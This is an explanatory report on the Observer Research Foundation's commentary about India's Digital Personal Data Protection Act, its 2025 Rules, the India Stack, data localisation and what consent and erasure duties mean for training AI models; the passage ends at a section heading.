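# The Observer Research Foundation on data protection, digital public infrastructure and AI in India

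## ORF and the laws and systems it writes about

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) is an Indian think tank based in New Delhi that publishes on foreign policy, economics, energy, security and technology. Since India passed its first general data protection law in 2023, ORF has covered how the law should work, whether data on Indians should stay in India, and the public digital systems Indians use to prove their identity, share records and make payments. These subjects bear on artificial intelligence (AI) because the law governs which personal data developers may use, and the public systems generate a good deal of personal data.

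ORF says it was founded in 1990, on the eve of India's economic reforms, and that its first task was to bring economists and policymakers together to present an agenda for those reforms. GIGA (2018), a Hamburg research institute that surveyed India's foreign policy think tanks, reports that ORF began as an initiative of Reliance Industries, a conglomerate with businesses from oil refining to telecoms. ORF now has offices in Delhi, Mumbai and Kolkata and two affiliates abroad, ORF America in Washington and ORF Middle East in Dubai, which dates from 2024 according to its *About Us* page.

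ORF is also close to the part of the Indian state that handles foreign policy. Since 2016 it and the Ministry of External Affairs have jointly held the Raisina Dialogue, a large annual conference on geopolitics, and DW's *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?* places ORF near the country's "foreign policy apparatus". But the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for data protection, and ORF's closeness to diplomats is poor evidence that it has influence there.

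Two ORF units cover data and AI. Anirban Sarma directs the first, which ORF's staff profile *Anirban Sarma* calls the Digital Societies Initiative and the World Economic Forum's *Anirban Sarma* calls the Centre for Digital Societies. Sarma's topics include AI, platform governance and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems on which governments and companies build services. Sameer Patil directs the second, the Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology. Patil works on technology and national security and, according to RUSI's *Dr Sameer Patil*, once served in the secretariat of India's National Security Council.

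### What ORF publishes, and in whose name

ORF reviews some of its publications more closely than others, but even the refereed ones express their authors' views, not the institution's. The most common format is the Expert Speak, a signed commentary of 800 to 1,500 words. Under ORF's guidelines for contributors, the web editor has the final say on an Expert Speak after copy-editing and a plagiarism check. Issue Briefs (3,000 to 5,000 words) and Occasional Papers (usually 5,000 to 10,000) go to at least one ORF expert and at least one outside referee. ORF says that it wants "plurality of thought and voice", so two of its authors can contradict each other without ORF's position having changed.

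MeitY published draft rules under the data protection law in January 2025, and ORF attended the ministry's consultation in New Delhi that February. The special report *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (Chandola, Ajaykumar and Tyagi, 2025) prints the comments that followed, introduced with the words "ORF submitted the following comments to MeitY". Although three people signed the report, ORF submitted the comments in its own name, so they are the nearest thing to an official ORF position on the subject.

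ORF's index lists its writing on the law up to April 2025. Trisha Ray called the new law an incomplete foundation in *Carte Blanche?*, an Expert Speak published on 23 August 2023, twelve days after enactment. A Marathi version followed in October. Kazim Rizvi and Shravishtha Ajaykumar's monograph *Privacy in Practice* came out in January 2025. On consecutive days in April, ORF published an Expert Speak by Purushraj Patnaik on consent and AI and the special report with the comments to MeitY. Ajaykumar is named on both the monograph and the MeitY comments, so the two are not independent evidence of what ORF thinks.

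### Who pays for it

ORF lists its donors and their payments by quarter under the heading "Declaration of Contributions". The latest financial year covered by both its domestic and foreign lists is April 2024 to March 2025. The domestic entries for that year add up to about 370 million rupees, including 225 million (roughly $2.7 million) from Reliance Industries. The foreign entries add about 185 million. Reliance therefore gave some 61% of the domestic money and 41% of the total. For 2017, GIGA put the company's share at 57% of 322 million rupees. Reliance gives more now than it did then, but other donors' contributions have grown faster.

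The second-largest donor in 2024–25 was the Indian arm of Aramco, the Saudi oil company, which gave 85 million rupees. The Gates Foundation came third with 42 million. Technology and payments companies gave much less. Microsoft gave about 7.5 million, Facebook's Indian company 5 million, Google about 4 million and Mastercard just over 1 million. Together, these four gave around 3% of the year's total. The Ministry of External Affairs gave about 15.5 million.

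The type of funding matters as well as the amount. ORF lists the Reliance payments as "Core Funding & General Grant" and every other domestic payment of that year as project funding. A project grant usually has a subject that a reader can check against the resulting publication. For example, the MacArthur Foundation's *Observer Research Foundation* page lists $50,000 in 2026 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion and related activities. Core funding supports the institution as a whole, so nobody can trace it to a particular text. In May 2026 ORF and Reliance Foundation (2026), the group's philanthropic arm, also released a joint study of the foundation's work in 3,000 villages.

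These figures show that ORF's largest funder and several of its smaller ones have to obey the law on which ORF advises the government, but they don't link any payment to a position on data protection. The overlap is a reason to check ORF's arguments carefully, though it doesn't show whether they are right.

### The Digital Personal Data Protection Act

India had no stand-alone data protection law until the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) of 2023. Before then, the Information Technology Act of 2000 regulated the use of personal data. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* is a clear guide to the DPDP Act's structure, based on the bill that the government introduced in Parliament in August 2023.

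The Act covers data about an identifiable individual only if the data was collected online, or collected on paper and then digitised. It applies to processing inside India, and to processing abroad when the purpose is to offer goods or services in India. In the Act, the *data principal* is the person the data is about, and the *data fiduciary* is the body that decides why and how to process it. Data may leave the country unless the government has restricted transfers to the destination.

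Consent is the main legal ground for processing. The data fiduciary must first give notice of what it will collect and why, and the data principal can withdraw consent at any time. A parent or guardian must consent for anyone under 18. The Act also allows certain "legitimate uses" without consent, including a purpose for which the person volunteered the data, a medical emergency, employment, and state benefits or services.

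A data fiduciary must make reasonable efforts to keep the data accurate, protect it against breaches, report any breach to the regulator and to the people affected, and erase the data once the purpose is met, unless a law requires it to keep them. Data principals can ask what data a fiduciary holds on them and have it corrected or erased. They also have a duty not to file frivolous complaints, which can bring a penalty of up to 10,000 rupees. The government can designate some bodies as *significant data fiduciaries*, for example because of the volume or sensitivity of their data. These bodies must also commission independent audits and carry out impact assessments.

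The Act requires much less of government bodies. They do not have to erase data after use, and the central government may exempt an agency from any or all of the Act's provisions on grounds such as state security and public order. PRS Legislative Research doubted that exemptions this wide would pass the proportionality test that India's Supreme Court applies to intrusions on privacy. It compared India with Britain, where intelligence agencies have similar exemptions from data protection law but need a warrant, approved by a judicial commissioner, to process datasets in bulk.

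Enforcement falls to the Data Protection Board of India, a body of four members that hears complaints online, investigates and imposes penalties. Appeals go to the telecoms tribunal. According to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), the government's own explainer, the ceilings are:

| Breach of duty by a data fiduciary | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing to take reasonable security safeguards | 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion, or about $28 million) |
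| Failing to report a breach, or violating the duties towards children | 200 crore rupees each |
| Any other violation | 50 crore rupees |

Members of the Board serve two-year terms, and the government can reappoint them. PRS thought the term too short for real independence, and noted that members of the Competition Commission serve five years.

The law took six years to reach Parliament in its final form, and the implementing rules took two more.

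| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | The Supreme Court holds, in the Puttaswamy case, that privacy is a fundamental right. In the same year the government appoints an expert committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna. |
| July 2018 | The committee delivers its report and a draft bill. |
| December 2019 | The government introduces the Personal Data Protection Bill, which then goes to a joint parliamentary committee for two years. |
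| August 2022 | The government withdraws the bill. |
| November 2022 | MeitY releases a new draft for comment. |
| August 2023 | Parliament passes the DPDP Act. |
| January 2025 | MeitY publishes the draft DPDP Rules, the detailed provisions without which the Act cannot operate. |
| November 2025 | The government issues the final Rules. |
| May 2027 | The phase-in period ends. |

The 2019 bill defined harm, which ranged from financial loss to unreasonable surveillance, and let people who suffered it seek compensation. It also gave people a right to data portability, which meant they could obtain their data in machine-readable form and take it to another provider. The joint committee wanted to keep these provisions, but the 2023 law contains none of them.

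MeitY received 6,915 comments on the draft Rules. The final version has 23 rules and seven schedules, according to The Leaflet's *India's new Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. As issued, the provisions on the Board applied at once, those on registering *consent managers* (intermediaries through which people give, review and withdraw consent) apply after a year, and most duties of data fiduciaries apply after eighteen months, in May 2027. For more than three and a half years after its passage, the Act therefore places few working obligations on the companies that hold Indians' data. The web page for MeitY's *Explanatory note to Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* advertised readiness workshops in Hyderabad and Kolkata for November 2026.

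### The India Stack, through one small loan

While Parliament and the ministry worked on the law, India was already running digital systems that move personal data on a very large scale. These systems are usually called the India Stack. The stack has three main layers, for identity, data sharing and payments, and a small loan can pass through all of them. Suppose a tailor wants to borrow 40,000 rupees for a sewing machine from a lender that has never dealt with the tailor.

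The lender has to verify the tailor's identity, and it does this through Aadhaar, the identity layer. Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the state links to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The tailor enters the number in the lender's app, and the Aadhaar authority sends a one-time code to the mobile number it has on record. Once the tailor types in the code, the authority returns a digitally signed record with the tailor's name, date of birth, address and photograph, so nobody has to visit a branch or photocopy documents.

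The lender must next judge whether the tailor can repay. A small trader may have no credit history but will often have bank statements showing a year of takings. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) is a framework for sharing such records with the owner's consent. In finance it works through *account aggregators*, companies that the Reserve Bank of India licenses solely for this purpose. The lender sends a request through the aggregator. The tailor sees on the phone which records the lender wants, for what purpose and for how long, and approves or refuses. If the tailor approves, the bank encrypts the statements and the aggregator passes them to the lender. The aggregator cannot read them because only the lender has the key.

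The lender looks at the cash flow, by hand or with a scoring model, and agrees to lend. It can then send the 40,000 rupees to the tailor's bank account within seconds over the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which connects accounts at different banks. The tailor can also use UPI to authorise a monthly repayment, which the lender collects automatically.

Under the DPDP Act, the tailor is the data principal and the lender is a data fiduciary. Once the duties are in force, the lender will have to use the bank statements only for the loan, unless the tailor agrees to other uses, and erase them when neither the loan nor any other law requires them. If it leaks them through poor security, the Board can impose a penalty of up to 250 crore rupees, though the Act gives the tailor no right to compensation. The Act's consent manager closely resembles the account aggregator but is not limited to finance.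 But the Act has no right to portability, so the tailor can send bank records to a lender only because the financial regulator built a channel for it and the bank joined. An online marketplace with five years of the tailor's sales data has no equivalent duty to hand it over.

If a government department instead offers the tailor a subsidy for the same machine, it can process personal data without asking for consent and can draw on data the state already holds from other schemes. PRS Legislative Research warned that combining records in this way could allow the state to profile its citizens.

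## ORF's submissions on the data protection law, 2023 to 2025

ORF sent MeitY recommendations on the draft data protection bill of November 2022, published Trisha Ray's article on the finished Act in August 2023, and sent the ministry comments on the draft Rules in early 2025. Ray's strongest objection was to the exemptions for government. ORF did not ask MeitY to narrow them in either submission, although Ray co-wrote the first.

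### The draft bill of 2022

ORF held a roundtable on the draft on 1 December 2022. *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2022* (Ray, Ajaykumar and Patil, 2023) lists 26 participants, six of them from ORF. The others included employees of Meta, Disney, the social media company ShareChat and the cryptocurrency exchange CoinDCX, along with lawyers, academics and members of digital rights groups such as the Internet Freedom Foundation. Ray, Ajaykumar and Patil wrote that the paper was not a consensus document, and they attributed no comments to participants, so readers can't tell which requests came from companies that the law would regulate.

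The discussion covered data that private organisations collect for government bodies, the rights of data principals, and transfers of data abroad. Ray and colleagues blamed careless security at the private organisations for major breaches over the previous five years and thought it essential to discuss their accountability. ORF's recommendations to MeitY cover foreign transfers, the Data Protection Board and the rights of data principals, but not data that private organisations collect for government bodies.

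ORF proposed co-regulation for the Board, in which the state and private companies implement rules together. Industry would develop enforceable standards on privacy and security, and the Board would keep them up to date with data principals' interests in mind. ORF argued that the government lacks the money and staff to do the work alone, and that co-regulation would bring more points of view into the regulator. The point about resources is good. ORF also presented co-regulation as a way to make the Board independent, but that argument is weak because the central government chooses the Board's members, and a bigger role for companies wouldn't change that.

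ORF's remaining requests concerned individuals. It wanted the law to restore extra protection for sensitive data, such as health, financial and biometric records, which earlier drafts had set apart. It pointed out that a single age limit of 18 treats a 15-year-old like a five-year-old. It also asked for protections for older people unused to digital services, and warned that fines for "frivolous" complaints could deter people with valid ones.

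Parliament accepted little of this. Under the *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, a health record gets the same basic protection as an email address. The nature of the data matters mainly when the government decides which bodies to designate as significant or to exempt, and when the Data Protection Board sets a penalty. The Act still treats anyone under 18 as a child, though section 9(5) lets the government lower the age limit for a data fiduciary whose handling of children's data is "verifiably safe". The Act has no special protections for older people, and it keeps the fine for frivolous complaints.

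### Ray's critique of the Act

Ray was at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, by the time of the August 2023 article for ORF. Ray thought the Act was good for the digital economy because it ended years of uncertainty for companies and allowed lighter duties for start-ups. Ray wrote that the start-up exemptions apply "in a regulatory sandbox", meaning a supervised trial, but section 17(3) has no such condition. The government can exempt start-ups and other data fiduciaries from duties that include giving notice and erasing data, after considering the volume and nature of the data they process.

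Ray called the Act inadequate as protection for individuals. Its most contested part was section 17(2)(a), which lets the government exempt state agencies on security and similar grounds. Ray recalled that one reason for wanting a data protection law was the large amount of personal data the state holds, such as biometrics.

The wording supports Ray's concern. When police process data to investigate a crime, section 17(1) lifts most duties but still requires them to keep the data secure, as PRS Legislative Research noted of the bill. An agency named under section 17(2)(a) has no duties under the Act for that processing, not even to keep the data secure. The exemption also covers whatever the central government does with data the agency passes to it.

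The government's stated grounds for section 17(2)(a) are those in the section itself, and the Press Information Bureau offered no further defence when explaining the final Rules. *The consent that was not* (Singh, 2026) sets out the practical case that supporters of the Act make for processing data without consent, then criticises it. A hospital can't delay emergency care to obtain consent, and a welfare scheme can't seek approval for every transaction. That is a fair defence of section 7, which lists the uses that need no consent, but it doesn't justify section 17(2)(a), because section 7 already lets the state process data without consent for national security. Section 17(2)(a) also removes the Act's other safeguards, including the Board's power to investigate. Some intelligence work may have to stay secret even from the Board, but that is an argument for separate oversight, such as the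 judicial approval Britain requires for bulk datasets.

Ray also criticised the remedies. Appeals from the Board go to the telecoms tribunal, and section 39 keeps civil courts out of matters within the Board's powers, a choice Ray thought "likely to raise eyebrows". People must first complain to the company, which has up to 90 days to respond. The Board then has six months to complete an inquiry and can extend that deadline by three months at a time. Either side can appeal within 60 days, and the tribunal should try to decide within another six months.

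A person who wins at the end of this process receives no money. As Ray pointed out, penalties go to the Consolidated Fund of India, the government's main account, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to compensation. Ray also contrasted the lack of compensation with the 10,000-rupee fine for frivolous complaints. Ray did not mention that the Act deletes section 43A of the Information Technology Act, which made companies liable to compensate people for negligent handling of sensitive data.

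Ray concluded that these clauses make it "prohibitive" for individuals to pursue a case. Citing a figure that only 38% of households are digitally literate, Ray argued that the people most vulnerable to harm are the least protected. "Prohibitive" is too strong, since the Act provides for a fee only on appeals. But people gain nothing by complaining and risk a fine, so few have much reason to do it, and those who struggle with online forms have even less. Ray's argument is weaker for duties that don't depend on complaints. For example, a company must report a breach to the Board, which can then investigate without a victim's complaint.

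### The draft Rules of 2025

ORF's comments on the draft Rules are more technical. ORF objects to keeping certain data inside India, but otherwise mostly asks MeitY to explain its terms. It seldom proposes wording.

The draft required anyone applying to register as a consent manager to have "sufficient capacity", a sound "general character of management" and directors with a reputation for fairness. Chandola and colleagues objected that the Board had no guidelines for judging these criteria. They also asked who would certify a consent manager's platform, and against which standards. The final Rules keep the same terms and leave the Board to publish the standards on its website, so the scheme depends heavily on a working Board. In August 2026 Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, called the Board "absent in fact". Applications opened on 13 November, and Verma (2026), in *DPDP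 Dilemma*, was still asking whether the Board was ready.

ORF's main concern about children was phone sharing. In poorer households, an adult may own the only device while the children do most of the browsing. If a 14-year-old opens a video app on a parent's phone, using the parent's account, the platform already holds reliable details of an adult. The parental consent rule gives it no way to find out that a child is watching unless the child says so. ORF was right about this gap, but its evidence was poor. It cited a figure that 82.1% of rural Indians aged 15 to 24 have internet access, but most people in that group are adults, and the figure doesn't measure phone sharing.

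ORF also feared that checking parents' government-issued identity details would create a store of sensitive data, and asked whether parents would have to consent once or repeatedly. The final Rules don't specify how often parents must consent. They let a parent use a virtual token, a code that confirms identity and age, but the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) already included that option.

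ORF found a conflict between two disability statutes. Under the National Trust Act of 1999, which covers autism, cerebral palsy and some other conditions, a guardian decides for the disabled person. Under the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act of 2016, a guardian helps the person decide. The draft Rules relied on both without saying whether someone with a guardian could ever consent alone. The conflict may be smaller than ORF suggested. A disability critique in ThePrint explains that the 2016 Act turned all such guardianships into limited ones, so even a guardian under the older law can't go beyond a specified mandate. It illustrates why this matters with a person who needs a guardian for financial planning but can still choose a burger on a restaurant's app.

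MeitY changed this rule in the final version. The draft counted a person with autism or cerebral palsy as disabled whether or not they could make decisions. The final rule covers only those who cannot make legally binding decisions even with adequate support. This helps people who can decide for themselves, but the test is still all or nothing, even though someone who can't legally sign a property contract may well understand a request for their email address.

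The draft also required significant data fiduciaries to check that their "algorithmic software" was unlikely to put people's rights at risk. ORF complained that the term could include any computer program and that nobody had explained what the check involved. MeitY then extended the duty to "technical measures including algorithmic software". ORF missed that the duty may also be too narrow. It covers software for hosting, displaying, storing, sharing and similar handling of data, but the list doesn't mention making decisions about people, so it is unclear whether a company would have to check a model that rejects loan applications.

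In its last comment, ORF asked what "techno-legal measures" the Board would use, as a "digital office", to avoid hearings in person. The final Rules define these measures only by reference to rules 20 and 22, which allow the Board and the tribunal to adopt them but don't describe them.

### What MeitY and Parliament adopted

| ORF's request | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra protection for sensitive data (2023) | No separate category | Not adopted |
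| Different treatment of younger and older children (2023) | Limit stays at 18; government may lower it for safe services | Partly adopted |
| Co-regulation with industry (2023) | No such role for industry | Not adopted |
| Rethink penalties for frivolous complaints (2023) | Penalty of up to 10,000 rupees | Not adopted |
| Guidelines for registering consent managers (2025) | Same broad terms | Not adopted |
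| Clarify parental consent, including on shared phones (2025) | Shared phones and frequency of consent not addressed | Not adopted |
| Require guardians' consent only where necessary (2025) | Only people unable to take legally binding decisions | Partly adopted |
| Clarify "algorithmic software" (2025) | Wider wording, no definition | Not adopted |
| Explain the Board's "techno-legal measures" (2025) | Circular definition | Not adopted |

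Even the partial matches don't show that ORF influenced the Rules. Its comments were one of 6,915 inputs, and others made the same argument about disability. The Press Information Bureau says that the inputs played a key role in shaping the Rules but doesn't say which ones. MeitY had also promised not to attribute comments publicly, so outsiders can't trace a change to its source.

India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that the government has since issued an order on some of these questions, covering data audits and consent for children and disabled people. Section 43 of the Act allows such orders to remove practical difficulties but not to contradict the Act, so this one could not have lowered the general age limit.

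Digital rights groups shared some of ORF's concerns. ORF cites an Internet Freedom Foundation article for its point that children may lie about their age, so the two are not independent sources for it. SFLC.in (2025), a digital rights legal group, also found the final rule on parental consent unclear, but its main complaint was that companies have no way to confirm that the adult is the child's parent. Adding such a check could worsen the privacy problem ORF raised, because proving a family relationship requires still more documents.

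SFLC.in also raised an issue that ORF's submissions and Ray's article left out. The Act amends the Right to Information Act, which people use to obtain government records, so that officials can refuse to release personal information. SFLC.in warned that this would block disclosure even in the public interest. The government replies that section 8(2) of the Right to Information Act still allows release when the public interest outweighs the harm. SFLC.in's warning therefore goes too far, but officials still judge when the public interest is strong enough.

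### What the consent rule means for training AI

In the Observer Research Foundation's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), Purushraj Patnaik, then a research intern, considered the law's effect on AI. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need vast amounts of text, and specialised models for medicine or banking need records that aren't public. Patnaik argued that developers who must ask for consent case by case will get much less data. People who face constant requests may also approve them without reading them, in which case consent would no longer protect them.

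The Act allows the legitimate uses in section 7 as well as consent, so Patnaik was wrong that it recognises only consent as a valid basis. But none of these uses obviously covers a company training a general-purpose model. The GDPR lets companies rely on "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the person's rights, but India's Act has no equivalent. Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* likewise warned that the focus on consent could make training harder. Patnaik's practical point therefore holds for most private developers.

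Consent also covers only the purpose stated in the notice, and only the data necessary for it. The lender that received the tailor's bank statements would need separate consent to train a credit-scoring model on them, because it can make the loan without training the model. A company with years of customer records has the same problem on a larger scale, since few of its customers will have agreed to AI training.

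Withdrawal of consent causes a further problem, because the company must then generally stop processing the person's data and erase it. A record is much harder to remove from a trained model than from a database, because training slightly adjusts the model's many numerical weights in response to each example, so no single part of the model holds one person's record. The surest way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it, which can be very expensive.

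It is unclear whether the Act requires this. Under section 6(5), withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so a developer could argue that the training was legal and that only the stored dataset must be deleted. But models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and running a model that can reproduce someone's address looks a lot like continuing to process their personal data. Neither the Act nor the Rules settles whether a model's weights can themselves be personal data. The final Rules also require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year, even if the user deletes their account. MeitY added that requirement after ORF had commented.

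Developers have more freedom with public data. Section 3(c)(ii) exempts data from the Act if the person made it public, or if someone else had a legal duty to publish it. The Act's example is a blogger who posts their own personal data on social media. The exemption doesn't cover a friend's post about that blogger, or a leaked customer list. A company that collects text from across the web gets all three kinds of data together and often can't tell them apart.

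The government has also cast doubt on the exemption. In August 2024 a junior minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of Parliament that the law requires consent for scraping public user data. The lawyer Ayush Sahay points out in IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* that this contradicts section 3(c)(ii). He also describes a research group that faced compliance questions over training a multilingual model on parliamentary debates. The group probably has a good case, because the text of an Act outweighs a minister's answer, but a cautious developer may not want to be the first to test that argument.

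Another possible route is the research exemption in Section 17(2)(b), which applies if nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular individuals and the research meets standards set in the Rules. BioSpectrum India's *Can DPDPA's Research Exemption Power Private Sector Breakthroughs?* (2025) predicted a narrow reading that would exclude most for-profit research. The Rules issued a month later don't exclude companies, but they don't define research.

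Patnaik wanted exemptions for particular sectors and supervised trials in which developers could use data under conditions. The government can grant the exemptions without a new law, because Section 17(5) lets it free any class of data fiduciary from any provision for a set period if it acts within five years of the Act's commencement. Patnaik also suggested that AI agents could manage people's consent for them. This might reduce the number of consent requests, but the Act requires consent to be specific and informed, and people who let software agree for them may know even less about what they have accepted.

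MeitY's November 2025 AI governance guidelines relied on existing laws, including the DPDP Act, and did not propose a separate AI statute. A month later, Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias in a legal gray zone* (2025) reported growing unease about whether the Act fits how developers build AI. MeitY has since launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training through DEPA, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The duties on consent, purpose and erasure don't apply until May 2027, so as of December 2026 developers have no rulings from the Board on how those duties apply to a trained model.

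## Data localisation, data sovereignty and AI development

*Data localisation* rules require companies to store or process some personal data inside the country. Governments often justify them by appealing to *data sovereignty*, the idea that a state should control how data about its people is collected, moved and used. ORF opposed a new localisation rule in its 2025 comments to MeitY, and an essay for ORF America questioned whether such rules help Indian AI.

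### Payment data and police access

India's strictest localisation rule is older than the DPDP Act. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India told payment companies to store payment data only in India. They may process a transaction abroad but must then delete the foreign copy. *India's Proposed Data Protection Law and an India-US Executive Agreement*, an ORF report by Srinivasan and Chhel (2022), calls this "hard" localisation. The milder form is *mirroring*, in which a company keeps one copy in India and may hold others elsewhere. In 2021 the Reserve Bank barred Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from taking on new Indian customers because they had not complied with the 2018 rule. It lifted the bans once they did.

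The Reserve Bank wanted access to payment companies' data so that it could supervise them. Most other localisation proposals had more to do with policing. Ray and colleagues wrote that the government's main reason for localisation was to get access to Indians' data in cybercrime investigations.

Suppose police in Pune are investigating an extortion case and need emails held by an American company. US law bars the company from giving the content of messages directly to foreign police, so the officers have to send a request through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which governments gather evidence for each other. Srinivasan and Chhel cite an estimate that such requests take ten months on average. The US bar applies to the company, so moving the emails to a server in Mumbai would not lift it, even though the Indian government expected police to get data more easily if companies stored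 it in India. ORF had already made this point about the US bar in *India-US data sharing for law enforcement*.

Srinivasan and Chhel examined another route, the US CLOUD (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data) Act of 2018. It lets the US government sign agreements that allow foreign police to send orders for data directly to American companies. The orders must concern serious crime, target a specific person, account or device, and be open to review by a court or another independent authority. The partner country must also protect privacy and show a commitment to the free flow of data across borders.

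India would have struggled to meet these conditions. Indian police officers could demand documents by written order without a judge's approval, and only government officials sat on the committee that reviewed interception orders. Localisation was another obstacle. Srinivasan and Chhel thought it could be a "deal-breaker". If it were, a policy meant to help the police obtain evidence would block a faster way of getting it. They still saw room to negotiate, because the data protection bill of the time mostly required mirroring. They also argued that India did not need to rewrite all its surveillance law. Britain, which signed the first agreement in 2019, had passed a separate statute requiring a court order for requests made directly to American companies, and India could do the same.

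The argument is convincing for emails and chat messages held by American companies, but it has little bearing on the payment rule. Payment records aren't the content of messages, and the Reserve Bank licenses the companies that hold them, so it has other ways to enforce its demands. The Cross-Border Data Forum, which promotes the American privacy scholar Peter Swire's criticism of localisation, backed the report, so the report's preference for an agreement is unsurprising. Carnegie Endowment (2020) was more cautious about the American model. It wanted India to draft its own model agreement on direct access to data first, so that other governments' positions would not set the terms of any negotiation.

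The government withdrew the data protection bill in August 2022, two months after the report came out. This ended the mirroring proposal, but the payment rule stayed in force. Police also kept the power to demand documents without a judge's approval, which Parliament carried over into the 2023 criminal procedure code, in force since July 2024.

### From types of data to countries and back

Each version of the data protection law has handled foreign transfers differently.

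| Text | Limits on sending personal data abroad |
|---|---|
| Bill of 2019 | Critical data stays in India, with narrow exceptions; sensitive data needs a copy in India and an approved transfer; other data may leave freely |
| Draft bill of 2022 | Data may go only to countries the government has approved |
| DPDP Act, section 16 | Data may go anywhere except countries the government has barred |
| Draft Rules of 2025, rule 12(4) | Significant data fiduciaries must keep in India any data the government specifies |

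Ray and colleagues welcomed the 2022 draft because it dropped the broad duty to store data in India, but they asked MeitY to publish its criteria for approving a country. They suggested following the European Union, which approves countries whose data protection is strong enough. They also wanted India to check that it could obtain data from an approved country when needed, and to keep all the data from ending up in the one place where most technology companies are based.

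The Act made the criteria unnecessary by replacing the list of approved countries with a list of barred ones. Ray wrote prematurely in August 2023 that this "lays to rest the debate over data localisation". Section 16(2) preserves any law that restricts transfers more tightly, so the Reserve Bank's rule survived. Conventus Law reads that clause as making the Act a minimum that sector regulators can add to. The Act also let the government add to the duties of significant data fiduciaries later, through rules.

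MeitY used that second power in January 2025. Under draft rule 12(4), significant data fiduciaries would have to keep in India any personal data that the government specified on the recommendation of a government committee. They would also have to keep the related *traffic data* in India, meaning the records of when the data moved and between which systems. The government didn't say in the draft which personal data it had in mind.

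### Did the rule exceed the Act?

Chandola and colleagues argued for ORF that MeitY had no power to make this draft rule because it went further than the Act permits. The Act allows data to flow abroad unless the government has barred the destination, but the rule would keep certain types of data out of every foreign country. Rules are subordinate to the Act they implement, so a court can strike one down as *ultra vires*, or beyond the ministry's powers, if it changes the Act or adds new law to it.

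ORF's comments mistakenly place the power to restrict transfers in section 10 instead of section 16, and attribute the free flow of data to section 12, which covers correction and erasure. These mistakes don't defeat the argument, but they obscure the distinction it depends on, because MeitY would rely on section 10.

Section 10 of the Act requires significant data fiduciaries to take "other measures, consistent with the provisions of this Act" that the rules lay down. Section 40 confirms that the government may make rules about those measures. MeitY can therefore argue that it was using a power Parliament gave it over a small group of companies. It can also argue that the rule does not conflict with section 16, which lets the government bar transfers to particular countries but gives companies no right to send data everywhere else.

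There are good counterarguments to this, although ORF didn't make them. Parliament dealt with foreign transfers in a separate section and chose to restrict them by country. Courts are often reluctant to let a government use a general power to escape the limits of a specific one. The "other measures" also come at the end of a list of assessments and audits, which check how a company handles data, and an export ban is a different kind of duty. The 2023 Act also dropped the 2019 bill's restrictions on transfers by type of data, which suggests that Parliament had moved away from that approach.

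ORF overstated the contrast between countries and types of data. Section 16 lets the government "restrict" transfers to a country, and that word might cover a ban on sending only health records there. If so, the government could reach much the same result as rule 12(4) by naming every country, though it would have to do so openly and lay each notification before Parliament. MeitY probably has the slightly better case, because "consistent with" normally requires only that a rule not contradict the Act. ORF identified a real legal risk but was too confident that the rule was unlawful.

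ORF also warned that the rule would hurt trade, burden small businesses and disrupt AI and cloud services. Its complaint about uncertainty is fair, since a company can't plan its data centres without knowing which data must stay in India. The point about small businesses is weaker, because the rule applies only to significant data fiduciaries. Most small firms would feel it indirectly, for example if a foreign software supplier raised its prices or left India. The Act also protects much of the outsourcing industry. Under section 17(1)(d), sections 10 and 16 don't apply to Indian companies that process foreigners' data under a contract with a client abroad.

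ORF used Mastercard as its example, but its comments describe the Reserve Bank's payment data requirement as if it came from draft rule 14. The requirement would have bound Mastercard even if MeitY had dropped every localisation clause.

### What the final Rules kept

MeitY kept the clause, with almost the same wording, as rule 13(4) of the final Rules. ORF had complained that nobody knew who would sit on the committee. New rule 13(5) requires it to include MeitY officials and allows it to include officials from other ministries, but doesn't require anyone from outside government. ORF had also asked whether the committee's advice would bind the government. The final Rules don't specify this, although the government can act only "on the basis of" the committee's recommendations.

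Rule 15 (rule 14 in the draft) lets any data fiduciary transfer personal data abroad, provided it meets any conditions the government sets on making the data available to a foreign state or a body that state controls. The rule could affect AI companies that store Indian data with an American cloud provider, because the CLOUD Act confirms that US authorities can order American companies to hand over data wherever they keep it. If India forbade a company to comply with such an order, the company would have to break either Indian or US law.

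These provisions take effect in May 2027. In *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, a column of September 2026, Dhumal complained that lawyers were already rewriting contracts as if the provisions applied, and noted that the government had published no list of barred countries. The government had apparently not specified any restricted types of data by August 2026 either, since Tampi's *Data localisation is not a binary question*, published that month, refers to restrictions that it "may notify". Until May 2027, older rules under the Information Technology Act let companies send sensitive personal data abroad if the recipient protects it to the same standard and either the person has consented or a contract requires the transfer.

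A significant data fiduciary that breaks rule 13(4) will face a penalty of up to 150 crore (1.5 billion) rupees. The Data Protection Board would have to impose it. According to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026), the government had not finalised any appointments to the Board by 14 November.

### Does keeping data in India help Indian AI?

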